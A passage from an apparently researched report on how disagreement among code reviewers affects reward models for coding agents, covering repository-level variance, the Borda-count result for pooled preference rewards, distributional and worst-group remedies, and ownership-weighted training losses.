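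κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

so 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The study's own minimum was 0.61, and even for the kind of design work on which the raters agreed most, κ was only 0.184. People can evidently look at the same pull request and come away with very different labels, but these labels didn't say which code anyone preferred. The raters also gave one set of original labels each, so nobody can tell whether they held different views or were guessing at an unclear scheme.

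### How much depends on the repository

If disagreement follows the project, outcomes should differ systematically between repositories. Russo (2026), in *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters*, measured how far they do for pull requests by coding agents. His main tool is the intraclass correlation, or ICC:

ICC = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

Here τ² is the variance between the typical values of repositories, and σ² is the variance among pull requests within one repository. An ICC of 0 means knowing the repository doesn't help predict the outcome, and an ICC of 1 means every pull request in a repository has the same outcome.

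Russo gives an example of two repositories, A and B, with three pull requests each. The waits are 1, 2 and 4 hours in A and 20, 40 and 80 hours in B. The waits are equally spread out within each repository on a logarithmic scale, but B's typical wait is 20 times as long as A's. Nearly all the variance is between the repositories, and the ICC is about 0.90. If the typical waits stayed the same but the longest wait in each repository were fifty times the shortest instead of four times, the ICC would drop to about 0.53. A high ICC can therefore come from large differences between repositories or from little variation within each one, so Russo reports the variances as well.

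He applied this to 25,841 agent pull requests in 392 public GitHub repositories, mostly from the first seven months of 2025, and measured the time from opening each pull request to merging or closing it. After he accounted for factors such as the size of the change, the agent that wrote it and the repository's language and popularity, the intraclass correlation (ICC) was 0.39, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 0.52. This means about two-fifths of the remaining variation was between repositories. Removing one unusual repository lowered the ICC to 0.31.

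Russo then compared agent and human pull requests in 280 repositories that had enough of both. The variance between repositories was 1.09 for agent pull requests and 0.62 for human ones, a ratio of 1.76 (interval 1.41 to 2.18). When waits run to several hours, the typical wait in a repository one standard deviation slower than average is about 2.8 times that in an average repository for agent pull requests and 2.2 times for human ones.

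This doesn't prove that projects want different code, because Russo measures what happens to pull requests, not what reviewers prefer. Repositories P and Q could have the same conventions but very different waiting times because P has two busy maintainers and Q has ten. Much of the waiting also isn't review. In the wider dataset, 57.7% of the merged agent pull requests were merged within six minutes of being opened. Repositories also differ in the agent work they receive. When Russo repeated the comparison on the size of pull requests, which authors set before anyone reviews them, he also found a gap between agents and humans.

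Whether a reviewer asks for changes is closer to a preference than waiting time is. Its ICC was 0.55 for agent pull requests and 0.43 for human ones, but these figures are on a different scale from those for waiting time and can't be compared with them. The measure also records only how often reviewers ask for changes, not what they ask for. If P's maintainers demand exceptions as often as Q's demand error values, the two repositories get the same score despite their opposite preferences.

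Russo's model also has no term for the reviewer. Ana and Ben's disagreement is included in σ² along with every other difference between pull requests in P. If one person does all the reviewing in a repository, that person's taste counts as a property of the repository. This must be common, given that 67% of the QtBase patches and 84% of the Qt Creator patches had only one reviewer. His results are a good reason to include the repository in any analysis of agent pull requests. The contributor documents of projects such as Django and Flask are still better evidence that projects' requirements really conflict.

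### Reviewers who see each other's comments

On platforms such as GitHub and Gerrit, a reviewer can usually read the earlier comments before forming a view. Suppose Ana and Ben would disagree on 30% of patches if they reviewed separately, but whoever reviews second adopts the other's verdict half the time. The records would then show disagreement on only 15%.

Thongtanunam and Hassan, in *Review Dynamics and Their Impact on Software Quality*, found that visible information about a patch seems to influence a reviewer's decision, but that this association was weaker than those for the patch's characteristics and for overall reviewing activity. This suggests that copying distorts the review records but is not the main influence on them.

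Some of the influence is also useful. Spadini, Çalikli and Bacchelli (2020), in *Primers or Reminders?*, ran a controlled experiment with 85 developers to test whether an existing comment about a bug narrows the next reviewer's attention. They concluded that such comments remind reviewers of bugs they would otherwise overlook, without making them worse at finding other kinds. The resulting agreement is real, because the second reviewer now knows about the bug. Agreement on matters of taste may be different. If Ben reads Ana's request for short helpers before he reviews the function, he may decide that arguing for inline code isn't worth the trouble. The experiment tested only bugs, so it doesn't cover this case.

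Reviewers also divide the work between them. Wurzel Gonçalves, Rani and colleagues (2025), in *Code Review Comprehension*, watched ten experienced reviewers carry out 25 reviews of real changes. Some read the existing discussion first to see what others had covered. One said the discussion might show that his time wasn't needed because "somebody already went deep into this". Another accepted understanding less of a change if a colleague could go deeper. When such a reviewer raises no objection, it doesn't show agreement, because they may not have looked closely at that part of the change. Reviewers who comment on different things may not disagree either, since one may have checked the tests because the other had already checked the design.

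Hirao and colleagues describe a practice called lazy consensus, in which reviewers stay out of a discussion once somebody else has raised a concern. A reviewer who would have given +1 then gives no score, and the patch never counts as divergent. Habits like this probably hide differences of taste more than differences about bugs, because a reviewer loses little by keeping quiet about taste.

Seeing earlier scores could also create disagreement. In 70% of the divergent patches in OpenStack and Qt, the positive score came first, and Hirao and colleagues suggest that reviewers may feel pressure to criticise a patch that is about to be merged. However, when the first score is negative, the patch's author often uploads a new revision before anyone else has scored the old one. The opposing scores then fall on different revisions, and the study doesn't count them as divergent, so patches whose first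 score was negative would be underrepresented among the divergent patches even if reviewers felt no pressure.

Independent second opinions may be even harder to find for code written by agents. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) reports that agents' pull requests get less independent review than human ones and involve less collaboration between people. Often the only person who looks at the change is the developer who launched the agent. Whether that review is independent depends on whether the agent counts as the author or as the developer's tool. Either way, a record with only one human verdict can't show whether reviewers disagree.

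### Repeated blind reviews

Records like these can't separate noise from real differences, and neither can developers' rejections of CodeRabbit's comments, which pit people against a tool. An experiment could do it by having several maintainers review the same patches without seeing each other's comments, and then having them review the same patches again later. The analysis would extend Russo's model, which splits variation between and within repositories, to four parts:

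score = patch + project + reviewer + residual

The patch part of a judgement reflects the differences in quality that all reviewers see between changes. The project part reflects views that a project's maintainers share and outsiders don't. The reviewer part reflects one person's consistent views over time, and the residual is whatever varies from one occasion to the next. Comparing pairs of judgements separates these parts, as the table shows with invented correlations.

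| Pair of judgements | Parts they have in common | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Ana now and Ana in three months, same patch in P | Patch, project, reviewer | 0.80 |
| Ana and Ben, same patch in P | Patch, project | 0.55 |
| Ana in P and a maintainer of Q, same change adapted to each project | Patch | 0.40 |

The patch would account for 0.40 of the variance here, the project for 0.55 − 0.40 = 0.15, and the reviewer for 0.80 − 0.55 = 0.25. The remaining 0.20 is noise, which no model could explain. A shared reward that doesn't take the repository as input could therefore explain at most 40% of the variance in scores. Adding the repository would raise the limit to 55%, and adding the reviewer would raise it to 80%. If the noise were 0.50 and the reviewer part 0.05, modelling reviewers would hardly be worthwhile.

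A workable version might recruit ten projects with four maintainers each and give each project 20 patches. Every maintainer would review all of their project's patches twice, which comes to 40 reviews per person and 1,600 in total. METR's four maintainers averaged about 86 each, so the burden on any one person is reasonable. The procedure could run as follows:

1. Choose patches that the projects refused as well as ones they merged, and hide who wrote them. Adapt some of the changes so that the same one appears in several projects.
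2. Have each maintainer review alone, with the project's tests and style checks running. Ask for a merge decision, a reason, and a choice between two versions of the code.
3. Repeat the reviews in a different order after three months, without showing the maintainers their earlier answers. Repeat a few of them after two weeks as well.
4. Show the maintainers each other's comments and let them change their verdicts.

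Choosing between two versions in the second step separates taste from strictness. The shorter interval in the third step helps detect changing standards, because a maintainer who is consistent after two weeks but not after three months has probably changed his mind for a reason. The order of the files within a patch should vary too. Wurzel Gonçalves and colleagues cite research in which reviewers left fewer comments on files that came later in a change, and if the order were fixed, this effect would look like a stable opinion about those files.

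The last step deals with the problem that Hirao and colleagues found in two-thirds of their mild conflicts. If Ana approves a patch and Ben points out a crash she missed, she will probably change her verdict after she reads his comment. If she still prefers helper functions after reading his argument for inline code, and preferred them three months earlier, a reviewer-conditioned model can learn that preference.

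Recruitment is the main obstacle, since METR found its four maintainers by cold email and this design needs forty. A smaller first test would be to repeat METR's scikit-learn reviews with both maintainers judging every patch, and to have each of them judge a third of the patches again later. With two people from one project, it couldn't measure how much of the disagreement comes from differences between projects, but it would show whether the maintainers disagree with each other more often than with their own earlier judgments.

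## What one reward does with contradictory preferences

A shared reward model must give each version of the code a single score, whether reviewers' disagreement is noise or a real difference. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proved that fitting one reward to everybody's judgements ranks the versions as a Borda count would, so the highest-scoring version can be one that would lose a direct vote against another.

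### The Borda count theorem

Suppose reviewers compare several versions of a function, and their choices depend on hidden context such as the repository they work in. The Borda score of version a is

B(a) = Σ P(a preferred to b), added up over every other version b

where P(a preferred to b) is the share of the pooled judgements on that pair that favour a. With three versions, one that always wins scores 2 and one that always loses scores 0. According to the theorem, a Bradley–Terry reward fitted to the pooled judgements ranks the versions in the order of their Borda scores.

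The theorem assumes a fixed set of versions, unlimited judgements, and pairs that come up equally often. It also assumes the model can give each version any score, independently of the others. It assumes nothing about why people disagree, so it covers careless reviewers as well as conflicting conventions.

The proof is short. Training settles on the scores at which changing any one of them would make the fit worse. At that point, the wins that the model predicts for each version match the wins it actually gets:

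Σ σ(r(a) − r(b)) = B(a)

If each version also ties with itself, both sides gain ½. The left side is then the same increasing function of r(a) for every version, so a version with a higher Borda score must have a higher reward. The survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives the proof in this form and traces the equation to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo. It also covers the case where some versions appear more often than others, with each opponent counted in proportion to how often it appears.

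Pooling does no harm if the hidden context is only noise. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that when this context adds the same kind of random error to every option, the pooled reward ranks options by their average value to people. Ben's change of mind between Monday and Friday is roughly this case. P and Q are different, because the repository changes the order of the options.

### Three ways to handle a failed lookup

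Suppose the customer lookup can raise an exception, return an error value, or return a silent default, which is an empty customer record with no sign that anything went wrong. P supplies 55% of the judgements, and its maintainers prefer the exception, then the error value, then the silent default. Q supplies the other 45%, and its maintainers prefer the error value, then the silent default, and put the exception last because it would crash their program.

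| Version | Beats exception | Beats error value | Beats silent default | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exception | – | 0.55 | 0.55 | 1.10 |
| Error value | 0.45 | – | 1.00 | 1.45 |
| Silent default | 0.45 | 0 | – | 0.45 |

The error value ranks first, although 55% of the judgements favour the exception over it. This is because everybody prefers the error value to the silent default, while the judgements in Q favour the silent default over the exception.

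Solving the equation above gives the error value a reward 0.53 higher than the exception's, and the exception a reward 0.99 higher than the silent default's. The fitted model therefore predicts that reviewers will choose the error value over the exception 63% of the time, when the true figure is 45%. More data wouldn't correct this, since the theorem already assumes unlimited data.

Training a coding model on these rewards widens the gap. Halpern and colleagues give the ideal result of training with the usual penalty for moving away from earlier behaviour:

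new probability ∝ old probability × exp(β · r)

where β sets how hard the training pushes. If the model used to write each version a third of the time, β = 1 raises the error value to 55%. With β = 5 it reaches 93%, in P as well as in Q.

Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda count as favouring broad acceptability, which can be a virtue in an election. Nobody ranks the error value last, but P and Q don't need a compromise because they don't share the function. Callers in P expect an exception, so they may not check a returned error value.

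### What else moves the pooled ranking

Nobody ranks the silent default first, but including it changes which option wins. Without it, the exception beats the error value by 55 to 45. The pooled reward therefore violates Arrow's condition that a third option shouldn't affect the order of two others. Under Halpern and colleagues' weighted version of the theorem, the exception wins if silent defaults make up less than 10% of the versions under comparison, and the error value wins if they make up more. How often a model writes silent defaults could therefore determine how P and Q report errors.

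Near-duplicates have the same effect, because ten slightly different silent defaults count as ten opponents. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives each version less weight the more close neighbours it has. This requires a definition of "close", which is harder to write for code than for prose because changing one line can turn an exception into an error value, while two functions with no line in common may behave identically.

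Trainers can also take a majority vote on each pair before fitting the reward. This gives the Copeland rule, which ranks options by how many direct contests they win. The exception wins both of its contests, so P gets its first choice and Q its last. Majority voting is rarely possible in code review because most pairs have only one judgement.

Comparisons also leave out how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot for college applicants, most of whom are well-off and would rather not read about a grant for low-income students. The feedback shows that most users prefer other content but not how badly a minority needs the grant, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. Similarly, a reviewer in P may find silent defaults merely untidy or may fear that they will corrupt customer records, but the comparison is the same either way.

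The Borda count also rewards dishonest voting. If P's maintainers claimed to prefer the silent default to the error value, the scores would become 1.10 for the exception, 1.00 for the silent default and 0.90 for the error value, and P's preferred exceptions would win everywhere. Reviewers are unlikely to do this on purpose because they have working software to maintain, but it becomes more tempting if a company tells its engineers that their reviews train everyone's coding assistant.

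Real reward models don't meet the theorem's conditions exactly. Code review compares the submitted version with the revision, so the pairs depend on what authors submit. A neural network also can't score each version independently, because all its scores depend on the same weights. Halpern and colleagues report a proof that a simple reward of this kind, once fitted, can rank one answer higher even when every annotator prefers the other. So a pooled reward could in principle put the silent default above the error value, even though both P and Q prefer the error value. The proof constructs an example, so it doesn't show how common such cases are.

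### When the repository is visible

If the reward model's input identifies the repository, the theorem applies to each repository separately. Within P, the exception has a Borda score of 2, the error value 1 and the silent default 0. Within Q, the error value scores 2, the silent default 1 and the exception 0. A single model can then learn both orders instead of a compromise between them.

Siththaranjan and colleagues found this effect by accident while trying to study hidden context in HH-RLHF, a set of human judgements of chatbot answers. People had judged half of it by which answer was more helpful and the other half by which was less harmful. A reward model trained on both halves handled them well because the harmlessness half consisted mostly of prompts meant to provoke bad behaviour, so the model could infer from the prompt which standard applied. To hide the context, they had to use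 GPT-3.5 to relabel a random half of the data by the opposite standard.

With the standard hidden, the models scored 187 pairs of answers to jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into harmful replies. The model trained only on harmlessness scored the harmful answer higher in 3.7% of pairs, the one trained only on helpfulness in 52.4%, and the pooled model in 25.1%. This is chat data with partly artificial labels, so the percentages don't transfer to code. But the mechanism doesn't depend on the subject, and a repository's files should identify its conventions at least as well as a prompt identifies a labelling standard.

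This removes much of the conflict between a shared reward and a project-conditioned one, since one model can be both. Atlassian's retraining result doesn't test this, because its ranker's only input was the text of the comments.

The review records contain Ana's and Ben's names, but a coding model usually has to write the function before anyone knows which of them will review it, and P's files contain both styles. Suppose they review equally often. Ana prefers the helpers, then the single split, then the inline code, and Ben prefers the reverse. Each version has a Borda score of exactly 1, so the pooled reward is the same for all three, and the coding model keeps writing whichever style it wrote before. If Ana reviews slightly more often than Ben, the helpers get the highest reward.

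Conditioning on the project is therefore the better way to handle conflicts like P and Q's, and it adds little overhead. It doesn't help with conflicts like Ana and Ben's. For those, a team can model its reviewers or agree on a rule. Writing the rule down makes it a project convention that the model can condition on.

### When the code gives too little evidence

A model can see the repository and still not know its convention. Suppose that among all the training repositories that look like the current one, a share q follow P's order and the rest follow Q's. The theorem then gives the following Borda scores:

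exception: 2q; error value: 2 − q; silent default: 1 − q

The model ranks the exception first only if q, the probability that the repository is like P, is above two-thirds. With no evidence, q is 0.55, so the model gives the pooled ranking. Suppose 90% of lookups raise an exception in repositories like P and 10% do in repositories like Q. If the model sees one existing lookup that raises an exception, q rises to about 0.92, well above the threshold. If it also sees a lookup that returns an error value, q falls back to 0.55.

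The percentages are invented, but they suggest that one or two clear examples could be enough, and that mixed examples are little better than none. A project halfway through a switch from error values to exceptions will look mixed, and most of its old code will follow the old convention. A new project may have no lookups at all, and its name won't help because the model has never seen it in training. Other requirements, such as Jinja's changelog entry, may not show in the files around the change. A reward model that gets only the changed lines is always in the no-evidence case, however consistent the project is.

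In all of these cases the convention has to come from somewhere else, such as an instruction file, a past review or a question to the maintainer. The model also needs to detect that it lacks this evidence. A single score can't show that, because an error value can score highest either as a compromise or because the project requires it.

### Predicting a spread of rewards

Siththaranjan and colleagues' remedy, distributional preference learning, keeps one model but has it predict a range of rewards for each option. In the simpler version, the model gives each option a mean μ and a standard deviation s, and the chance that people prefer a to b is

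Φ( (μ(a) − μ(b)) / √(s(a)² + s(b)²) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the result into a probability much as σ does. In the pooled lookup example, the exception should get a large s because it is P's favourite and Q's last choice. The error value should get a smaller one.

On the relabelled chatbot data, the spread did reveal the conflict. The share of the variation in rewards that the visible input explains (r²) was 0.89 for the model trained only on helpfulness, 0.77 for harmlessness alone, and 0.53 for the two together. Scoring each answer by the bottom 1% of its predicted range then required it to look good under either standard. In a second version of the method, which predicts probabilities for ten possible reward levels, this cautious scoring cut the rate of preferring harmful answers from 32.1% to 13.4%, while accuracy on ordinary helpfulness questions stayed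 at 66.2%. The standard pooled model had 25.1% and 68.2%, so the new method was safer only with the cautious scoring, and it was slightly less accurate.

Cautious scoring makes sense when one of the conflicting standards is about harm, but it is a mistake when both are conventions. It would favour the error value in both P and Q even more strongly than ordinary pooling does, because the exception is risky for anyone who doesn't know which repository they are in. It is better to use the spread to decide when to check the convention. If the exception's range of scores is wide, the agent should look for P's rule or ask for one.

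Reward models don't yet reliably detect which comparisons people disagree on. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested this on two sets of chat comparisons in which several people labeled each pair. Annotators clearly disagreed on 39% of the pairs in one set, MultiPref, and 24% in the other, HelpSteer2. The researchers trained reward models on each set and measured how often the models predicted people's choices and how well they separated contested pairs from agreed ones. The detection score is the chance that a model rates a random contested pair as more contested than a random agreed one, so guessing gives 0.5.

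| Reward model | MultiPref: choices predicted | MultiPref: detection | HelpSteer2: choices predicted | HelpSteer2: detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, all labels | 0.648 | 0.438 | 0.678 | 0.489 |
| Mean and spread, original method | 0.533 | 0.549 | 0.574 | 0.573 |
| Mean and spread, Zhang and colleagues' method | 0.664 | 0.615 | 0.684 | 0.582 |
| Probabilities for scores 1 to 5 | – | – | 0.659 | 0.648 |

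The Bradley–Terry model was no use for detecting conflict because it gave contested and agreed pairs similar score gaps, even when it trained on every annotator's label. The original distributional method detected conflict slightly better than chance but was much worse at predicting choices. Even the best detector, which scored 0.648, would raise many false alarms and miss many real conflicts.

The better methods also needed more detailed data than code review provides. Zhang and colleagues used several labels per pair and recorded how strongly each annotator felt, while most pull requests get one verdict. The disagreement rates don't apply to code either, because the most common cause of disagreement in both datasets was how long an answer should be.

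One reason for the original method's weakness is that comparisons alone can't determine the size of the spread. If both means and both standard deviations double, the formula above gives the same probability. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) describe the general problem in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* and prove that two rough labels on individual answers solve it. In code review, decisions to merge or reject a version might serve as such labels, though they depend on much besides the code.

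A single mean and spread also describe a bell curve, but the exception's rewards should have two peaks, one for P and one for Q. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) presents a model that can predict several peaks. On the HelpSteer2 data, the model predicted several peaks more often where annotators disagreed more.

Even a perfect spread wouldn't show what kind of disagreement lies behind it. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that anonymous choices between two options can't settle this. If people split evenly, each person may be tossing a coin, or half may firmly hold each view, or nobody may have a preference and the form forced them to pick. The right responses are to average, to personalise and to ask, and the data look identical in all three cases. Repeated labels from the same people, like the repeated blind reviews proposed earlier, would separate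 firm views from coin tosses. Let D₁ be how often two randomly chosen people disagree and D₂ how often one person contradicts their own earlier answer. Then

D₁ − D₂ = (lasting disagreement) / 2

Detecting when people have no preference requires letting them abstain. Saravanan and colleagues tested their formulas only on synthetic data, with 512 ordinary labels per question, whereas a version of a function in P gets one or two labels.

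### Protecting the worst-served group

Another remedy changes the goal of training. Instead of maximising the average reward, trainers choose the model whose worst-off group does best:

maximise, over models, the minimum over groups g of the average reward r_g

Suppose a repository's favourite version scores 2, its second choice 1 and its last choice 0, and the model can't see which repository it is in. If it always writes error values, P gets 1 and Q gets 2. The worst-off group does better if the model writes exceptions a third of the time and error values otherwise, which gives P and Q an average of 1.33 each. A random mixture may be tolerable in chat, where every user gets a separate answer, but in code it would leave both projects with functions that report errors in two ways.

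The objective also requires information that pooled comparisons lack. Halpern and colleagues report that one comparison per person isn't enough to distinguish a population in which everyone is indifferent from one split evenly between two camps with strong opposing preferences, but two per person are enough under mild conditions. Regular maintainers leave many more than two reviews, but occasional reviewers may leave only one.

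The worst-group objective also requires trainers to know the groups. They do when the groups are repositories, but then they can show the model the repository, which removes most of the conflict without a new objective. If they use the worst-group objective anyway, a project with five unusual reviews can hold back the model's performance on thousands of others.

A model that can see the repository can still learn rare conventions badly, because common ones supply most of the training data. According to *PAFO* (2026), a paper on personalised reward models, a model trained on mixed data tends to learn the majority's preferences. Its remedy is to train a separate copy of the model further on each minority group's data, so there is no longer a single model. A simpler step is to report accuracy for each repository separately and collect more examples where it is lowest.

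### Dropping or down-weighting contested pairs

Trainers can also remove the pairs on which people disagree or treat them specially, as Zhang and colleagues suggest. They recommend removing such pairs from evaluation benchmarks too. Their detector found the 50 most divisive prompts in WildBench, a set of real chat requests on which another language model grades the answers. Of those prompts, 21 divided people over whether the chatbot should refuse, and 8 were ambiguous. The grading model scored the complying answer higher in every refusal case, so a chatbot that refused would lose marks on questions where people disagree.

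Removing contested pairs from code training data discards the conventions. In the lookup example, both pairs that include the exception are contested. The only remaining comparison prefers the error value to the silent default, which leaves no evidence for or against the exception. If the model then scores the exception at the neutral value of zero, the ranking is the same as before, with the error value first, even though P's convention is no longer in the data.

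*Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) proposes a gentler rule for adapting a global reward model to minority groups. It gives a minority judgement less weight the more strongly the global model favours the opposite answer, on the assumption that larger disagreements are more likely to be errors. That assumption is probably backwards for project conventions. Flask prohibits the issue numbers that Django requires, so a judgement can strongly contradict the global model and still be right for its project. The rule works better for judgements about correctness. If one reviewer approves a password in the source code and everyone else objects, that approval should get little weight.

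Filtering out bad labels also doesn't protect a model from real differences between annotators. *PrefMoE* (2026) compares several reward models on simulated control tasks, keeping the number of pairs fixed while raising the number of simulated annotators from 10 to 100. As the pool grew, a model that filters out suspect labels got notably worse, and a single-encoder model, which has to represent everyone's criteria in one place, got worse fastest. The PrefMoE model, which has several specialised parts, hardly changed, but with only 10 annotators it had almost no advantage over the single-encoder model. A small team with one style may therefore lose little by pooling its reviewers' preferences, although simulated annotators differ in whatever ways the researchers programmed.

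### Experiments on pooled preferences

The clearest measurements of the harm from pooling preferences also come from a simulation. For *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026) created 60 artificial raters in three groups of 20. One group preferred concise answers of 20 to 35 words, another detailed answers of 60 to 90 words, and the third technical answers of 40 to 60 words. Raters followed their group's preference 80% to 85% of the time. They made 971 comparisons on 20 prompts, and Gopinadh and colleagues held out a quarter of the raters for testing.

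They trained one simple reward model on everyone, then used clustering to sort the data into three sets and trained a model on each.

| Group | One shared model | Three models |
|---|---|---|
| All raters | 46.9% | 67.9% |
| Group 0 | 41.2% | 68.8% |
| Group 1 | 56.2% | 63.5% |
| Group 2 | 40.3% | 73.1% |

The shared model did worse than chance overall. Gopinadh and colleagues attribute this to a majority group dominating two minorities, but the groups were equal in size by design, so size can't be the reason. The group the model served best may have held the middle position, as one would expect from the Borda count, but they didn't test this.

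The gain from separate models may be overstated, because the clusters came from the answers that raters preferred, and Gopinadh and colleagues don't say whether they assigned test raters to clusters using the same choices that the models then had to predict. Almost all the preferences in the simulation also conflict. In code review, P and Q would agree about a crash or a leaked password, and a shared model would learn from both, just as training on several kinds of judgement improved *Themis*'s accuracy on readability. The simulation shows that pooling can fail badly when groups want opposite things, but its 21-point gain doesn't estimate what a software company would gain by separating its projects.

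People may also disagree less than comparisons suggest, because they can find several answers acceptable. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 Malaysian participants about 107 prompts on subjects such as religion, language and work. Each prompt had three machine-written answers, and three participants marked each answer as acceptable or not. For 85 prompts (79%), at least two of the answers were acceptable to two or more participants. A system that keeps only the most popular answer would discard the other acceptable ones.

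Chua and colleagues see this as a sign that different cultural perspectives support different answers, but the 79% is weak evidence for that. Participants accepted 625 of the 963 answers they judged, or 65%. If each had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80% of the prompts would have had two or more answers approved by a majority. When Chua and colleagues required all three participants to approve, the share fell to 21.5%, against about 18% expected by chance. The participants' written reasons show some thoughtful support for the less popular answers, but the numbers mostly reflect how readily participants accepted answers. That matters too, because forcing them to choose between two acceptable answers would have recorded a disagreement that hardly existed.

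Some disputes in code review are probably like this. Ana may ask for helpers but still be willing to merge Ben's inline version, and the comparison between the submission and the revision records only her request. But code review sometimes records acceptability directly. Gerrit's default votes, for example, separate mild objections from blocks. A reward trained to predict which versions a project would accept, with a mild preference among those, would treat the exception in Q as a failure and Ana's helpers in P as one of several good answers. Tests and compilers already reject many versions of a function. Of the rest, reviewers probably accept fewer on questions of convention than on questions of taste, but the Malaysian study can't show how many.

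## Weighting experienced reviewers, and the risk that one reviewer's taste dominates

A pooled reward gives every comparison the same weight, so reviewers influence it in proportion to how much they comment. Another way to handle contradictory reviews is to give experienced reviewers more weight. This should improve the model if they are right more often, but if they only hold firmer opinions, the model will learn those opinions.

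### Why experience might deserve more weight

Suppose a change is equally likely to contain a bug or not, and a reviewer judges this correctly with probability p, independently of the other reviewers. The most accurate way to combine their verdicts is a vote in which each reviewer has the weight

ln(p / (1 − p))

A reviewer who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.20, one who is right 60% of the time gets 0.41, and one who guesses gets 0. The 90% reviewer should therefore outvote five 60% reviewers who all disagree with her. This argument assumes that the question has a right answer, so it doesn't apply to Ana's preference for short helper functions, which has no probability of being right.

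Trainers don't know p for bugs either, so they need a proxy, and experience is the obvious choice. Lin and Thongtanunam cite research finding that parts of a program were more likely to have defects when their reviewers had little experience writing or reviewing them. Which kind of experience matters is less clear. A study at Microsoft found that reviewers gave more useful comments on files they had worked with before. But in a study of the OpenDev project, general coding experience mattered most, and familiarity with the file made no significant difference.

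Lin and Thongtanunam also compared 88 comments by reviewers with very high shares of a project's work and 88 by reviewers with none. The experienced reviewers explained their reasoning more often, by 34 percentage points, and wrote more about defects, missing checks and faulty logic, while the newcomers wrote more about names and formatting. In one pair of examples, a reviewer with a large share of a folder's past work warned that an empty value would crash the code, and a newcomer said that a dot would look better than a semicolon in some messages.

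### A loss weighted by ownership

Lin and Thongtanunam measure experience by ownership. Authoring ownership is the share of past commits that the reviewer wrote, and reviewing ownership is the share of past pull requests that the reviewer commented on. They calculate both at three levels. For a file at arch/arm64/kernel/module.c, the repository level covers the whole project, the subsystem level covers everything under "arch", and the package level covers only the folder that holds the file. They calculate ownership as of the day of the comment, so a comment from a reviewer's first week keeps its low weight even if the reviewer later becomes the main maintainer.

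The model learns to write review comments by predicting each word from the code change and the words before it. The experience-aware loss multiplies the usual penalty for wrong predictions by a weight:

loss = e^(1 + ownership) × Σ −log P(next word | code change, earlier words)

Errors on a comment with a larger weight add more to the training loss, so that comment has more influence on the model. Ownership runs from 0 to 1, so no comment can count more than e, or about 2.7, times as much as another. Most differences are much smaller. Reviewing ownership at the package level has a standard deviation of 0.27, so comments from a reviewer one standard deviation above average count about 31% more than those from an average reviewer.

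The weight has four versions, which use authoring ownership, reviewing ownership, their average, or the larger of the two. Each version has three levels, giving 12 models. Lin and Thongtanunam trained the models on 141,259 comments from 519 GitHub projects and tested them on other projects. For comparison, they trained CodeReviewer, an existing model for the same task, on the same comments without weights. They then had people assess 100 comments from each model.

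| Comments out of 100 | CodeReviewer, no weights | Average of the 12 weighted models | Best weighted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicable to the code change | 42 | 47.8 | 54 |
| About functional issues | 7 | 11.0 | 16 |
| With an explanation | 8 | 12.5 | 18 |
| Same point as the human reviewer | 20 | 20.8 | 23 |

The paper's headline gains over CodeReviewer are 29% more applicable comments (54 versus 42) and 129% more comments about functional issues (16 versus 7). Each is the best of 12 results, and they come from different models. The model with 54 applicable comments found 12 functional issues, and the one with 16 functional issues had 46 applicable comments. On each measure, only one of the 12 models beat CodeReviewer by a statistically significant margin. All 12 found more functional issues than CodeReviewer, which is encouraging, but they were all compared with that one model on the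 same 100 code changes, so an unlucky result for CodeReviewer would make all 12 look good. The averages in the table better indicate what a new user of the method should expect.

Lin and Thongtanunam had earlier tried a stronger treatment, repeating comments in the training data if the reviewer had at least 5% ownership. Those models produced 38 to 44 applicable comments, about the same as CodeReviewer, but 16 to 20 comments with explanations. They had learned to explain more, as experienced reviewers do, without becoming more reliable. This is some evidence that giving reviewers extra weight can transfer their style more easily than their judgement.

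### Whether the weights separate expertise from taste

The loss gives each comment a single weight, whatever the comment is about. Suppose Ana has an ownership of 0.4 and a newcomer has 0.05. Ana's report of a crash and her request for short helpers both get a weight of e^1.4, or 4.1. The newcomer's correct report of a crash gets 2.9, so it counts for less than Ana's style preference.

Ownership also measures a reviewer's activity, not their accuracy. If one of Q's maintainers has spent years approving code that ignores failed lookups, that maintainer has high ownership despite a bad review record.

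The best evidence that the method passes on expertise is that the models raised extra functional issues on projects that were not in the training data. A habit tied to one project would be unlikely to help on another, so this suggests that the models learned something general. But tastes can be general too. A preference for short functions applies to almost any program, and the annotators judged only whether each comment suited the code change, not whether the project would want it. In one case, a generated comment suggested renaming "fc_fit_scheduler" to "BasicTrainScheduler" in a Python project. It looked applicable until the annotators considered that Python's style guide doesn't allow the new name's format.

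The counts by topic don't settle the question either. One category covers changes to the structure of code, including moving code into or out of separate functions, which is what Ana and Ben disagree about. CodeReviewer made 3 such comments in 100, the weighted models made 2 to 7, and a model trained on repeated comments by frequent authors made 9. The categories don't record which change the comments asked for. If frequent authors mostly want separate functions, a model that makes more of these comments would be spreading their taste, even though the higher count looks like better coverage.

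Trainers could reduce the problem by applying ownership weights only to comments about functional issues and giving all comments about style the same weight. They would have to sort the comments first, but this should be feasible, since Lin and Thongtanunam's annotators agreed closely on the categories (κ = 0.86). To check whether the weights pass on more than one person's taste, trainers could take two experienced maintainers of the same project, weight only one, and see whether the model gets better at predicting the other's comments. If it does, the weights have passed on something the two share.

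### Reviewing is already concentrated

Even without ownership weights, a small share of reviewers does most of the reviewing. In *Factoring Expertise, Workload, and Turnover into Code Review Recommendation*, Hajari, Malmir and colleagues (2023) counted reviews in five large open-source projects, including Rust, a programming language, and Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines. The busiest 20% of reviewers did 75% to 84% of the reviews, and 80% on average. In Rust, 1.5% of the developers did a quarter of the reviewing. The typical reviewer took part in two to four reviews a month, while those at the 95th percentile took part in 25 to 51.

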